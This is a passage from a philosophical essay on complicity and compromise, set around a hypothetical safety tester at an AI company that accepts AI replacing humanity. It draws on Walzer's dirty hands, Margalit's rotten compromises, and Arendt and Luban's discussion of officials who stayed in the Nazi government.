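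The authors allow exceptions. Their rough impression is that many ethicists would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, though some would accept 10 times and others would require more than 1,000. If the harm is an unintended side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough. The authors think it could be justified to enter a harmful industry to improve it, preferably in a position that does not directly inflict the harm, but they advise anyone considering this to consult people outside the industry.

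### Mara and her likely successor

Suppose Mara lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points compared with leaving her post empty, and her likely successor would lower it by 0.06. These invented figures account for both the faults each would catch and the extra danger from sales that their reports make possible.

| Percentage points | Risk removed by catching faults | Risk added by helping sales | Net reduction in risk |
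|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Successor | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Mara adds 0.04 percentage points by staying. With eight billion lives at stake, that is 3.2 million lives in expectation, compared with the 8 million she would claim if she assumed nobody would replace her. If her successor is as good as she is, staying adds nothing, however valuable the testing is. If the successor would achieve 0.12 points, her staying makes things worse by 0.02.

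If replacement removed the wrong, Mara could ignore the harm from sales in the table, because her successor would cause just as much. If it does not, she should count the full 0.02 against the 0.04 she adds. The ratio is then two to one, which is at the bottom of the range 80,000 Hours suggests for side effects and far below what it suggests for serious wrongs.

Several facts about hiring would change the result:

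- **Whether the company would fill the post.** If there is a one in four chance that it would not, the successor's expected contribution falls to 0.045 and Mara adds 0.055. Important posts often stay empty when a skill is in high demand, according to *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.
- **How good the next candidate is.** Todd notes that employers often find hiring hard, so their first choice may be much better than their second.
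- **How long the gap would last.** Mara already knows the models and the people who decide on releases. A successor might catch up within a year, after which the 0.04 would vanish.
- **What the successor would do otherwise.** Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the comparison with a single replacement because each move opens another vacancy. If Mara's successor would leave a university post in which she lowers the risk by 0.02, and nobody fills it, Mara's staying is worth 0.06. If someone worth 0.01 would fill it, the figure is 0.05.

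Mara can find out some of this by looking at who replaced the last few testers to leave, how long their posts stayed empty, and whether the newcomers' findings delayed releases as often as their predecessors' did. Todd suggests that job applicants ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them, though an insider might not want to ask because the question could reveal that she was thinking of leaving.

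Even with good evidence, small errors could reverse the answer, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If each person's net figure could be wrong by 0.03 in either direction, Mara's staying might lower the risk by 0.10 points or raise it by 0.02. She is also estimating her own merits against a stranger's. The 0.10 may also be too generous. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another essay on the forum, expresses doubt that one extra researcher at a leading AI company would substantially improve the odds, even if that researcher resisted the company's incentives. A full comparison must also include what Mara could do after leaving.

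80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) applies the same reasoning to real AI jobs. It rejects the excuse that taking a slightly harmful job makes no difference because so many other people want it. A job offer suggests that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so each recruit adds to their total output. Yet the article considers some safety jobs at these companies among the most valuable available, partly because they are so hard to fill. Whether a person's skill makes her presence better or worse therefore depends on the job.

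### When every company says it

AI companies use a similar argument to justify building dangerous systems, saying that a less careful rival would lead if they stopped. 80,000 Hours takes a version of this argument seriously. It says an unusually responsible company might reduce the danger from careless ones by moving faster, but only if such a company exists.

The argument is weaker for companies than for Mara. If she leaves, someone else fills her post. But the number of companies in a race isn't fixed, so a careful company that joins may just add another competitor and give the others a reason to hurry. Every company can also believe it is more careful than its rivals, which can't be true of all of them.

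Suppose three companies are building the same technology. The chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent if all of them slow down and 10 per cent if all of them race. If only the most careful company slows down, the chance is 11 per cent, because the other two take the lead. That company can truthfully say that it lowers the risk by one point by racing. If the others believe the same about themselves, all three race, and together they raise the risk from 4 per cent to 10.

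Defenders can reply that no company can choose the 4 per cent world by itself, because some rivals will race whatever anyone else does, so the real choice is between 10 and 11 per cent. A company near the front can also influence its rivals in ways that a company that has dropped out cannot. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out how the company would release its systems safely and seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar structures. 80,000 Hours adds that slowing down now might make later progress faster and more dangerous, because the supply of computing power would keep growing in the meantime.

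This is a good reply if the rivals would race regardless. But if some of them would slow down if others did, a company that keeps racing helps prevent the best outcome. So a company that relies on this reply should seek an agreement that would make it unnecessary, and say what terms it would accept. Three companies that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would have no reason to break such an agreement, but it would be much less stable if one of them cared more about winning.

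Mara's chief executive could hardly use this argument in good faith, because he would not slow down to avoid a takeover, and a rival would have to be remarkably reckless to be less careful than he is. Mara's presence may still make the claim believable. If her reputation convinced investors that this was the careful company, and their money sped up the race, the added danger would count in her row of the table but not in a little-known successor's. An extra 0.05 points would turn her 0.04-point advantage into a 0.01-point disadvantage.

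## When may someone bargain with leaders whose aim is wrong?

Suppose Mara's comparison with her successor clearly favours staying. A strict consequentialist would say she does nothing wrong by staying. But the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) argued in *Political Action* that a person can be right to do something and still be guilty of a wrong for doing it. He called this having dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently.

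### The politician who orders torture

Walzer's main example is a politician who wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace and independence for the colony. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels during a terrorist campaign there. The authorities have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, the location of several bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so often and angrily while campaigning. He orders the man tortured anyway, to save the people in the buildings.

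For Walzer, the politician makes the right decision and also commits a moral crime. He has done what he himself believes to be wrong, so he should believe that he is guilty, and be willing to admit it and perhaps do penance. This goes beyond the sadness that St Augustine's melancholy soldier feels about killing in a just war, which Augustine did not think wrong. Walzer regards the politician's willingness to admit guilt and perhaps do penance as the only evidence he can offer the public that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it, since a politician without morals would pretend he had done nothing wrong.

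Guilt is also different from guilty feelings. In some firing squads, a few of the rifles hold blanks, so that no member knows whether he killed the prisoner. If the execution is just, the blanks spare innocent men some distress. But suppose one of them thinks the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, he can't have held that belief very seriously. The division of labour in a large company offers similar comfort, because each employee can suppose that someone else's work created the danger. If Mara means what she says about the danger, that thought should not console her much.

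### Can one act be both right and wrong?

The obvious objection is that this is incoherent, because the politician ought to do the act if it is right and ought not to if it is wrong. Walzer was responding to two philosophers who denied that such dilemmas are real. Richard Brandt argued that the right guidelines and calculations would always show either which option was right or that the choice did not matter. R. M. Hare thought that apparent dilemmas arise when the simple moral principles people are taught conflict with more reflective reasoning, which ought to prevail.

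Williams's idea of a moral remainder offers one reply. Walzer quotes his remark that many people recognise the thought that an action can be the best one on the whole and yet involve "doing something wrong". Calling the action best compares it with the other options, while calling it wrong means that the agent did not honour somebody's claim on him. Suppose a woman promises to visit two dying friends on the same evening, and a train strike means she can reach only one. She should go to the friend who has nobody else, but few people believe that this decision cancels her other promise and leaves her owing the second friend nothing, not even a phone call.

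Critics can accept this without agreeing that the person is guilty. A driver who swerves to avoid a child and dents a parked car owes the owner for the repair, but he has hardly done wrong. Walzer mentions that Robert Nozick thought someone who breaks a rule for good reasons might still have a "duty to make reparations", which Nozick did not call guilt. Some utilitarians, including Hare, add that it is useful for people to feel guilty about breaking good rules because they will then break them less readily. Walzer replies that someone who believed only that guilt was useful would have no reason to think himself guilty, and would gradually stop feeling it.

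That answers the utilitarians well, but it does not show that Nozick's more modest description is too weak. The torture case suggests that it sometimes is. Paying for the prisoner's medical treatment would not be enough, because the politician did something to him that the politician believes nobody may do to anyone. He also owes the prisoner an admission. Mara's position is between the politician's and the driver's. She might never injure anyone, but she knowingly helps to expose people to a danger they have not agreed to, so she too owes them more than compensation.

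### An employee whom nobody elected

Walzer thinks the problem of dirty hands is most dramatic in politics because politicians claim to act for other people while also serving themselves, rule over those people, and use or threaten violence. He adds that people can also get their hands dirty in private life, and sometimes should. So his account of guilt could also apply to an employee.

Walzer's account of why the politician must act is harder to apply to Mara. A candidate who runs for office makes a commitment to everyone who thinks the election important, and once in office, he is responsible for what happens to them. He can't fairly keep his hands clean at their expense. Walzer doubts this is true of everyone else, and thinks people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. Mara's employer gave her a job, but nobody outside the company asked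 her to take part in something wrong on their behalf. She may therefore leave even if staying would do more good, whereas the politician may not decline to decide about the bombs.

Mara also lacks his authority to make deals for others. In *Compromise and Representative Government*, Kirshner (2018) warns against treating even an elected leader's agreements as if the citizens had made them. F. W. de Klerk made the compromise that ended apartheid, but his signature did not show that white South Africans respected their black compatriots, and many did not. Representatives' compromises often harm other people and can make the representatives harder to hold to account. Voters can at least remove a politician who bargains badly, but the people Mara hopes to protect can't remove her, because they don't know who she is.

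One reply is that they would approve if they knew, since her staying lowers a risk they all face. This justifies some of what she does. A passer-by may pull a stranger out of a river without asking, but he may not sell the stranger's house to pay for the rope. Similarly, Mara needs nobody's permission to find faults in a model, or to give up things of her own, such as her salary, free time or credit for her work. She has no comparable right to give up the public's chance to hear about a danger, or humanity's say in its own future.

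### What she would owe afterwards

Walzer compares three pictures of the person with dirty hands. Machiavelli's prince wins glory if he succeeds, but Machiavelli does not say what the prince thinks of himself. The sociologist Max Weber's political hero knows what he is doing and suffers for it all his life. Walzer distrusts this picture because the hero decides his own punishment, and nobody else can check whether he undergoes it. He prefers the picture in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill for their cause and accept execution in return. Walzer does not want politicians executed, but he likes the idea of a definite penalty that fits a definite crime. However, there is usually nobody to impose such a penalty.

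Nobody would impose a penalty on Mara either, so she would have to find other ways to answer for the wrong she did. She could admit to her colleagues, and eventually the public, that her reports helped the company sell models she considered dangerous. Luban quotes the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's observation that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget they chose evil, and admitting the wrong would also protect Mara against that.

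She would also owe an account of what she did to whoever is entitled to judge it, such as a regulator, a court or a public inquiry. She would need to keep, and give them, a dated record of what her team found, which findings the chief executive overruled and what she signed. Private regret would not be enough, because she would then answer only to her own conscience, which is why Walzer is suspicious of Weber's hero.

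Mara can repair some of the harm. If a hospital bought a model because of a report that she later found to be too reassuring, she can make sure the hospital gets the correction. She can give away the shares that rose in value because of her work. But if the catastrophe happened and humanity died out, nobody would be left to compensate or to hear her account. So while the outcome is still uncertain, she has to make whatever amends she owes for helping to impose that risk.

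An insider who bargained with the project's leaders can't treat humanity's survival as proof that she did no wrong. Walzer rejects the view, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people who do terrible things for a good end are guilty only if the end never comes about. He argues that outcomes have many causes, which often combine in ways that owe a lot to luck. He thinks "history has no powers of absolution", though the people an act wronged might forgive it once they see the result.

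### Bad compromises and rotten ones

So far Mara has only had to answer for her own work. If she stays, she may also have to make agreements with a man whose attitude to humanity's future she thinks is wrong. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) calls an agreement dirty if people ought to make it despite the wrong it involves. It distinguishes dirty agreements from rotten ones, which some philosophers think nobody should ever make. The idea of a rotten compromise comes from the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit.

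*Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. Margalit defines cruelty as a pattern of behaviour that wilfully causes pain and distress, and humiliation as treating humans as nonhumans. The people who suffer are usually not a party to the agreement.

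Most bad compromises are not rotten. In his 2010 book (German edition *Über Kompromisse*, 2011), Margalit lists shady deals with doubtful motives, poor deals that exchange something valuable for trinkets, and shabby deals that exploit the weaker side. Any of these may be justified if the alternatives are worse. Rotten compromises are never justified, though they are sometimes excusable. He singles out cruelty and humiliation because he thinks morality depends on recognising a shared humanity, so a regime that denies this shared humanity attacks morality itself.

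Margalit's examples show that an agreement can be rotten for different reasons. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks the agreement was rotten because it was made with Hitler, when it should already have been clear that Nazism rejected the idea of a shared humanity. He does not think the terms themselves were rotten. If a respectable statesman of the democratic Weimar Republic had asked for the same land in the name of self-determination, his argument might have been mistaken, but it would have been a moral one. In a talk on his book, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), Margalit added that the Czechoslovaks came to Munich but could not even present their case.

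The fault in the United States Constitution was in its terms. Its framers were impressive people, but they accepted slavery, allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required free states to return those who escaped. Margalit asks whether the framers could have believed in good faith that the union would help to end slavery, and how soon. He sets the limit at about one generation, because nobody may sacrifice the whole lives of some people to give their successors a better world. He calls this the desert generation test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. Even the 1808 date, which applied only to imports, was close to this limit. In the lectures he thought the union had probably undermined slavery more than it maintained it, but by 2009 he was calling the recognition of slavery a cockroach in the soup, meaning that it spoiled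 the whole agreement.

*Cockroaches and Compromise* (Starr, 2012), a review of the book, describes a third case. At Yalta, near the end of the Second World War, Churchill and Roosevelt tacitly agreed to forcibly return about two million Soviet prisoners of war and refugees to Stalin. Margalit thought the Allies' larger aim of defeating the Nazis was right, but that they could have resisted this demand or stopped the transfers sooner.

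He does not forbid every deal with murderers. According to The New York Review of Books, his reasoning can be used to defend the wartime alliance with Stalin as a justified compromise. In the lectures he also admitted that "come what may" was an overstatement. People should accept even a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation, but not for any other benefit. By that standard, someone could pay a murderous regime to release prisoners it would otherwise torture. The book is stricter, allowing an excuse for such a compromise but not a justification. As Walzer explains, an excuse usually admits a fault, while a justification denies one. So on the stricter version, a person who saves lives through a rotten deal still has dirty hands.

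Starr reports that the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson think the limit of one generation is arbitrary. They generally favour any compromise that improves on the status quo, unless it would block a better improvement later. Starr agrees that the limit is arbitrary but sees a use for Margalit's strictness. A leader who takes it seriously should tremble before signing anything that lets an inhumane regime continue, and Gutmann and Thompson's rule would not have that effect.

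Compromising on a principle is morally bad in one respect even when the compromise is nowhere near rotten, as Lepora has stressed. Suppose Mara wants eight weeks for testing and settles for six because the office needs the computers. She has lost something she wanted. But if she agrees to describe a model as safe when she thinks it is not, she has agreed to do something she believes is wrong. A good enough result may justify this, but it does not make the false description harmless. Lepora and Goodin take the same view of justified complicity in *On complicity and compromise*.

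Kirshner counts an agreement as a compromise only if at least one side knowingly accepts less than it would most prefer. By this definition, if Mara comes to think that calling the model safe is perfectly all right, she has changed her mind and is no longer compromising. She would feel better about the agreement, but the people who relied on her description would be no safer.

### Can a risk of extinction make an agreement rotten?

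Margalit wrote about states, so his rule may not cover a company. *Margalit & Limits to Political Compromise* (Gillot-Assayag, 2026) says that he applies it to international relations and does not extend it to ordinary individual morality. But Margalit himself says that the line between personal and political bargains is not always clear. He mentions Robert Oppenheimer, who helped build the atomic bomb in what the physicist Freeman Dyson described as a bargain for the chance to do physics on a grand scale. He also discusses King Leopold II of Belgium, who ran the Congo as his private property while, by Margalit's figures, half its population died. In 1884 and 1885 Leopold gave France and the United States trading advantages in return for recognising his rule. Margalit regards those treaties as thoroughly rotten, and thinks they were private contracts only in a legal sense. If a company could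 decide the future of humanity, its legal status would not exempt its agreements from Margalit's rule.

Margalit's reason for the rule supports calling an agreement that helps such a company rotten. He defines humiliation as treating humans as less than human, and a leader who thinks it acceptable for AI to take over treats them as a dispensable stage in the universe's history. The people at risk had no say, like the Czechoslovaks at Munich. The desert generation test seems to fit even better. Margalit says that people may choose to sacrifice themselves for their children, but nobody may impose the sacrifice on them. A person who accepts human extinction for the sake of a richer future for AI would impose that sacrifice on everybody alive, and their children would not benefit either.

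Under Margalit's definition, a compromise with a company that carelessly risks a catastrophe does not seem to be rotten. The definition requires cruelty, meaning a pattern of wilfully caused pain, and such a company does not intend to hurt anyone. It also requires an order with lasting victims, whereas extinction would leave no victims to humiliate and no human society to govern. Counting every risk of a terrible outcome would stretch the rule too far, because governments that keep nuclear weapons accept some chance of destroying most of humanity, and agreements with all of them would then be rotten. Margalit wanted to forbid only a tiny subset of political compromises, so that people would remain free to make the others.

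Mara's chief executive is unlikely to make the agreement rotten simply by being a party to it, as Hitler did at Munich. Nazism excluded some human beings from morality, while he ranks no group of people above another and merely thinks that other kinds of mind could matter as much. Margalit would object that morality concerns people simply because they are human, but successionists deny that premise, and they can do so without wanting to persecute anyone. According to Commonweal, Margalit found compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than compromise with Hitler's because Stalin's, for all its cruelty, did not reject shared humanity in the same way. A leader who actively wanted humanity dead would be much closer to the Munich case.

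On balance, a risk of extinction alone does not make an agreement rotten in Margalit's sense. An agreement that made human extinction more likely could still be worse than many rotten ones, but Mara would have to judge it by its likely effects and by what she was entitled to give up. Agreements about life after a takeover are different, because they can set up an order that people would live under.

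### A safety team in return for public silence

Suppose the chief executive offers Mara ten more testers and access to every model before release. In return, she must never publicly criticise the company over safety, even after she leaves.

There are good reasons to accept. Ten competent people might find faults that nobody else would, while her criticism might get a day's attention. Many jobs require discretion, and colleagues speak more frankly when they know they won't be quoted in a newspaper. Margalit's definition does not cover the agreement, since promising not to criticise a company doesn't set up a regime.

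But she is only partly entitled to promise silence. She can give up the satisfaction of speaking, but other people may need what she knows to protect themselves. The agreement also weakens a check on the company that made it, which is the effect Kirshner warns about. Her silence would matter most if the new team found something alarming and the chief executive released the model anyway. The public would still see a well-staffed safety team, and the one person who could explain that he had ignored it would have promised not to. She would also have agreed in advance not to give the account she owes of her part in the work.

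Gutmann and Thompson's exception could also apply. A larger team improves on the present situation, but if Mara's evidence would have persuaded a legislature to require independent testing, her silence prevents a greater improvement.

The chief executive's first offer is a bad compromise, though not a rotten one. She could make it acceptable by narrowing her promise. She might agree to keep commercial secrets and private conversations confidential, but remain free to answer regulators and to speak if the company releases a model against her team's advice. If the chief executive agreed to the larger team but refused those exceptions, that would suggest he wanted the deal to secure her silence.

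### A delayed release in return for help with training

Now suppose he offers to hold back the next model for three months if Mara helps train it. She knows where earlier models fail, so her help would make the new one more capable as well as more reliable.

Delay can be very valuable. In three months, someone might find a fault, or a government might finish a rule that would bind every company. The Allies also worked with Stalin, whose aims they rejected, to prevent something worse. If Mara's methods mainly stopped the model from deceiving its users, some of what she gave up would serve her own purpose.

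However, the delay ends after three months, while the company keeps her methods. If those methods save one month on each later model, the company will be back on its original schedule after three more models and ahead of it from the fourth. Her part in the wrong would also grow, moving from the tester's contribution towards the engineer's in Lepora and Goodin's formula, and she could not take the help back.

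Starr reports a condition that Gutmann and Thompson took from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. A compromise should "embody or recognize" the principle a person is trying to realise, even if it falls short of it. Mara's principle is that nobody should release a model without good evidence that people can control it. A delay until a fixed date does not meet Mill's condition, because the company will release the model in three months whatever she finds. The company could meet it by delaying release until the model passes a test both sides have agreed in advance, even if the test is easier than she would like.

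With such a test, the agreement could be a dirty compromise, meaning one that she ought to make although it involves a wrong. Without the test, she would be giving lasting help in return for a pause that may change nothing. The agreement would not be rotten if the leader were indifferent. But if the leader wanted AI to kill people or rule them by force, and her training would help it do so, the agreement would come very close to helping establish an inhuman regime.

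### A say in how humanity is replaced

The chief executive's last offer is a seat on a committee that will plan the transfer of power to AI. Mara could influence how fast the transfer happens, whether people keep their homes and incomes, and what goals the AI systems have. In return, she must accept that it will happen and stop opposing it.

The best argument for accepting the seat is that Mara may be unable to prevent replacement but could still make it less cruel. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this argument depends on whether she can prevent it. A future that humans control is worth 1, replacement in which people live comfortably is worth 0.5, and replacement in which they die is worth 0. If replacement happens, Mara's seat raises the chance that people live comfortably from 20 to 40 per cent. But her acceptance may also make replacement more likely, because the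 company can tell its staff and the public that even its leading critic has agreed.

| Chance of replacement without the deal | Expected value without the deal | Chance of replacement at which the deal stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.19 | none, since even certain replacement would give 0.20 |
| 10 per cent | 0.91 | 11.25 per cent |

If replacement is almost certain, her acceptance can't raise the odds enough to outweigh the better treatment. If it is unlikely, an increase of a little over one percentage point cancels the benefit. The chief executive therefore has an incentive to tell her that replacement is inevitable, and she should not take his word for it. Margalit judges past societies by what he calls their live options, the possibilities that a significant number of people at the time supported. He thinks abolition was a live option for the American founders,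 although the Constitution they agreed on accepted slavery. As long as many people and governments are trying to keep AI under human control, refusing replacement is a live option too.

The offer is also barely a compromise. Margalit expects both sides to make concessions, and Churchill complained that Hitler made almost none at Munich. A chief executive who doesn't mind what happens to humanity gives up very little by letting Mara plan how it will be treated, while she gives up her whole objection. Margalit observes that people sometimes compromise by redescribing their dispute, as when two sides stop arguing about who owns a holy place and discuss who may use it. Redescribing this dispute would settle it in the chief executive's favour, because the two would stop discussing whether AI should replace humanity and discuss only how.

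Whether the agreement is rotten depends on what the committee plans. If AI systems would kill people or keep them in misery, Mara would be helping to establish an order of cruelty and humiliation, and Margalit's ban covers even passive agreement to that. If people would live comfortably but have no say in anything important, the order would not be cruel. Margalit uses a separate word, "indecent", for agreements that contribute to treating humans as nonhumans without being cruel.

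A defender of the comfortable version could deny that it humiliates anyone. Children and hospital patients let others decide for them without losing their humanity, and people might be grateful to a wise AI. Gillot-Assayag points out that people can disagree widely about what is humiliating. Some white Southerners felt humiliated when the United States ended segregation, and that was no reason to keep it. But children grow up and most patients go home, whereas this arrangement would treat every adult as permanently unfit to govern. Gillot-Assayag also suggests that in a peaceful democracy the definition of a rotten compromise may need to include agreements that disregard democratic procedures. By that definition, the comfortable version would also be rotten.

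Mara should refuse on either definition while there is a viable alternative, because the decision is not hers to concede. She can still argue for less cruel plans without promising to accept any of them. Her answer could change if the takeover had already begun and nobody could stop it. Accepting the seat might then be the only way to protect people from something much worse, and Margalit's exception would allow it. She would be much like someone negotiating with a murderous regime for the lives of its prisoners, and would still owe the survivors an account of what she had agreed to.

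## What did officials achieve by staying in a cruel government?

After 1945, many Germans who had served the Nazi state said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. They argued that they had helped at least some people, while those who withdrew had thought only of their own souls. Hannah Arendt answered them in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay that The Montréal Review republished in 2023. She observed that the people who made this argument were usually civil servants, whose expertise the regime needed to survive, and rarely people who had conspired against Hitler.

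### Arendt's case for going home

Arendt thought the word "obedience" misled people. She argued that an adult who carries out an order, unlike a child who obeys, supports the person who gave it, because no leader can accomplish anything without help. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, she wrote that "in politics obedience and support are the same". On this view, an official's private disgust makes no difference, because the regime gets the same work from him.

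She did not ask officials to be heroes. She thought no such government could last if enough people refused to support it, even if they didn't rebel. She also thought that someone with no power at all had a valid excuse for not trying to change events. The people she admired had mostly asked themselves whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things, and had stayed out of public life when the answer was no.

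Arendt also warned that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget they chose evil, and she believed totalitarian governments exploited this deliberately. The Nazis tightened their measures against Jews gradually, and at each stage officials cooperated because they thought refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. Someone who compares each new measure only with a slightly harsher one can end up taking part in mass murder while always choosing what seems the less bad option at the time.

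Luban describes another mechanism, which he says Arendt might have added. When something alarming but ambiguous happens, people look around to see whether anyone else is alarmed. Because everyone is doing this, each person sees calm colleagues and concludes that things can't be so bad. An official who secretly objects looks like one who approves, and his presence makes the next doubter less confident. In an extreme example, Eichmann said that seeing nobody at all who opposed the murder of the Jews did the most to soothe his conscience.

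A regime collapses for lack of staff only if a great many people leave, and Luban objects that very few will. But a single official can weaken the reassurance that colleagues give one another by no longer contributing to it. Resigning has this effect only if colleagues know the reason, and an official who objects aloud can have the same effect without leaving. So the argument from reassurance is stronger against staying quietly than against staying at all.

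### Room to resist

Luban tests Arendt's view against the cases of two lawyers who stayed in government under the Third Reich. He reasons that if officials could do real good even there, she must be wrong about milder governments too. The answer depends largely on what he calls *Spielraum*, or room to resist, which is how far an official can object or obstruct before superiors dismiss him or shut him out.

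Milder governments do not always allow more dissent from their own officials than cruel ones do. A law professor Luban knows was once a tax lawyer for the US government. When the Reagan administration wanted to let religious universities discriminate by race and keep their tax exemptions, she objected that this was illegal, and her superiors fired her immediately.

In a Jotwell review of Luban's article, the legal scholar Roiphe suggests that Arendt may have been so strict because Nazi Germany was so extreme, and that the decision whether to stay should also depend on how evil the regime is. Arendt's text gives this some support. She distinguished ordinary dictatorship from totalitarian rule, under which anyone in public life was implicated, and wrote that most of what she had to say applied to totalitarian rule.

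Luban wrote with present-day populist governments in mind, but he firmly states that there is "no moral equivalence". He compares only the structure of the dilemma, in which a person with some influence must decide whether to keep working for leaders who are doing wrong. The same disclaimer applies to Mara's case, because her company is not murdering anyone and she can resign or protest without risking prison. The history may help her judge how much an insider can change and how easily insiders can overestimate their influence, but not how bad her employer is or how guilty she would be for staying.

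### Bernhard Lösener and the definition of a Jew

Bernhard Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. By his own account, his superior telephoned late on 13 September 1935 and ordered him to fly to Nuremberg the next morning, because Hitler wanted to announce race laws at the party rally and nobody had drafted them. Lösener said the drafters gave Hitler four versions over two days, and Hitler chose the mildest. Historians doubt some of this, because the ministries had already done a lot of preparation and nobody has found the four drafts.

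The Nuremberg Laws reduced anyone who counted as a Jew to second-class status. A law of April 1933 had expelled anyone with one Jewish grandparent from the civil service, and party radicals now wanted to count anyone with a single Jewish great-grandparent as a Jew. Lösener fought for a much narrower definition. The November decree generally required at least three Jewish grandparents, although it also covered people who had two and practised Judaism themselves.

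Lösener spent years defending this line. He used only practical arguments, such as that a wider definition would turn every family with a Jewish relative against the regime, because he believed that anyone who appealed to pity had already lost. Some of his successes did not last. Within weeks of the laws, Hitler gave a spoken order not to enforce a paragraph that Lösener had worked hard to include. Lösener later drafted a letter recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He defended it as a way to save them from death, and said he had first made sure that sterilising them would be technically impossible.

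Shortly before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned that Germans had murdered deported German Jews near Riga. He asked for a transfer but continued the ministry's work on Jews for the fifteen months until his new job began. In 1944 he sheltered a fugitive from the plot to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested him. He would probably have faced execution if the war had gone on.

Lösener estimated that exempting half-Jews from the laws had protected 100,000 people. He also claimed to have saved 20,000 lives by persuading Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, not to deport Jews in mixed marriages. Luban raises five doubts about this record:

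1. Lösener counted names in registers, and an exemption on paper did not guarantee anyone's safety. Only about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them by hiding. Himmler may also have had reasons for sparing people that had nothing to do with Lösener.
2. The regime would almost certainly have turned on the half-Jews if the war had lasted longer or Germany had won it. Lösener knew that the SS ignored his ministry's advice, so he had little reason to expect his exemptions to last.
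3. He assumed that a party zealot would have replaced him. But his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, was partly on his side and might have appointed someone similar.
4. He held the job for about ten years, and the battles he described took up only part of that time. He said little about the rest of his work, which was probably not harmless.
5. His presence may have helped to make a criminal government look normal.

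The third doubt alone could make his achievement much smaller, because someone else chosen by Stuckart might have won most of the same exemptions. The fourth and fifth doubts are about harms he left out. Luban still accepts that he probably saved many people, perhaps thousands.

Luban also thinks Lösener disproves Arendt's warning about forgetting, because he opposed persecution from beginning to end. That seems generous, since Lösener said he had regarded the laws as an outrage every minute he was drafting them, but also called the result a great success and believed it gave Jews "a solid foundation for the future". Luban himself calls this self-deception, because laws that enshrined racism prepared the public for something far worse. Lösener may never have come to approve of persecution, but he came to take pride in a milder form of it, which is fairly close to what Arendt predicted.

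### Helmuth James von Moltke and the laws of war

Count Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start. He practised international business law in Berlin, where much of his firm's work in the 1930s was helping Jews and others leave Germany. He had qualified as a barrister in England and considered emigrating, but in 1939 he joined the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, as a civilian adviser whose job was to get the armed forces to obey international law.

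In his letters to his wife, Freya, Moltke describes one argument after another. In November 1939 he opposed a measure of economic warfare in a meeting where 25 people were against him. He lost the vote, got his chief's backing the next morning and won the case two days later. In March 1940, after another defeat, he insisted on recording his dissent. An admiral read it, agreed and promised to raise it with Hitler, who issued an order the next day adopting Moltke's conclusion. Moltke does not name the issue in the letters, but his biographers think it was the shooting of French prisoners.

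In 1941 he headed off an order for the Gestapo to assassinate the British ambassador to Switzerland. That September he helped stop a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed. Other victories were much smaller. He once delayed the conscription of Dutch, French and Belgian civilians for forced labour, and was glad that this gave hundreds of thousands of people ten more days of normal life.

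Moltke also failed often. In 1942 he shamed his immediate superior into objecting to Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos, but the order stood. In November 1941, before 24 men at the Foreign Ministry, he attacked a decree that would make German Jews abroad stateless, including those the regime had deported. He wrote that he had halted it for the moment, but the government issued it on 25 November, less than three weeks after the meeting. Luban counts this among the occasions when Moltke swayed his superiors, but it looks more like a short delay.

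Moltke had exceptional freedom to resist. He had a famous military name and sympathetic superiors, and the Abwehr kept its own personnel files, which partly shielded its staff from Gestapo investigation. Luban argues that Moltke also created some of that freedom himself by objecting when others who agreed with him stayed silent. Moltke wrote that once one man took a stand, a surprising number of others would too. However, in the meetings where he was outnumbered by more than twenty to one, he did not persuade the majority. He won by appealing to their superiors, which was possible only because someone at that level would listen.

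His work outside the office put him in the most danger. He had gathered a secret group, now known as the Kreisau Circle, to plan a Germany after Hitler. The Gestapo arrested him in January 1944 for warning someone about a provocateur. Gestapo investigators discovered the group after the July plot, and the regime executed him in January 1945. He had kept his job despite openly objecting to Hitler's orders, so an official in his position could dispute a great deal on legal grounds and survive.

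The evidence for Moltke's work is better than the evidence for Lösener's. Moltke wrote his letters within days of the events and wasn't trying to persuade a court, whereas Lösener's account comes from postwar interrogations and testimony and a memoir he wrote in 1950. Moltke's colleague Wilhelm Wengler also wrote a short memoir, which mentions Moltke's frequent failures. But the letters are much better evidence of what Moltke argued than of how many lives he saved by arguing it. Luban grants that someone counting only lives saved would probably rank Lösener higher.

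### How far two cases can refute Arendt

Luban was inclined to agree with Arendt when he began the study, but came to think her answer was too simple. He concludes that staying can be right for people who have room to resist and use it, and that Arendt is right about everyone else.

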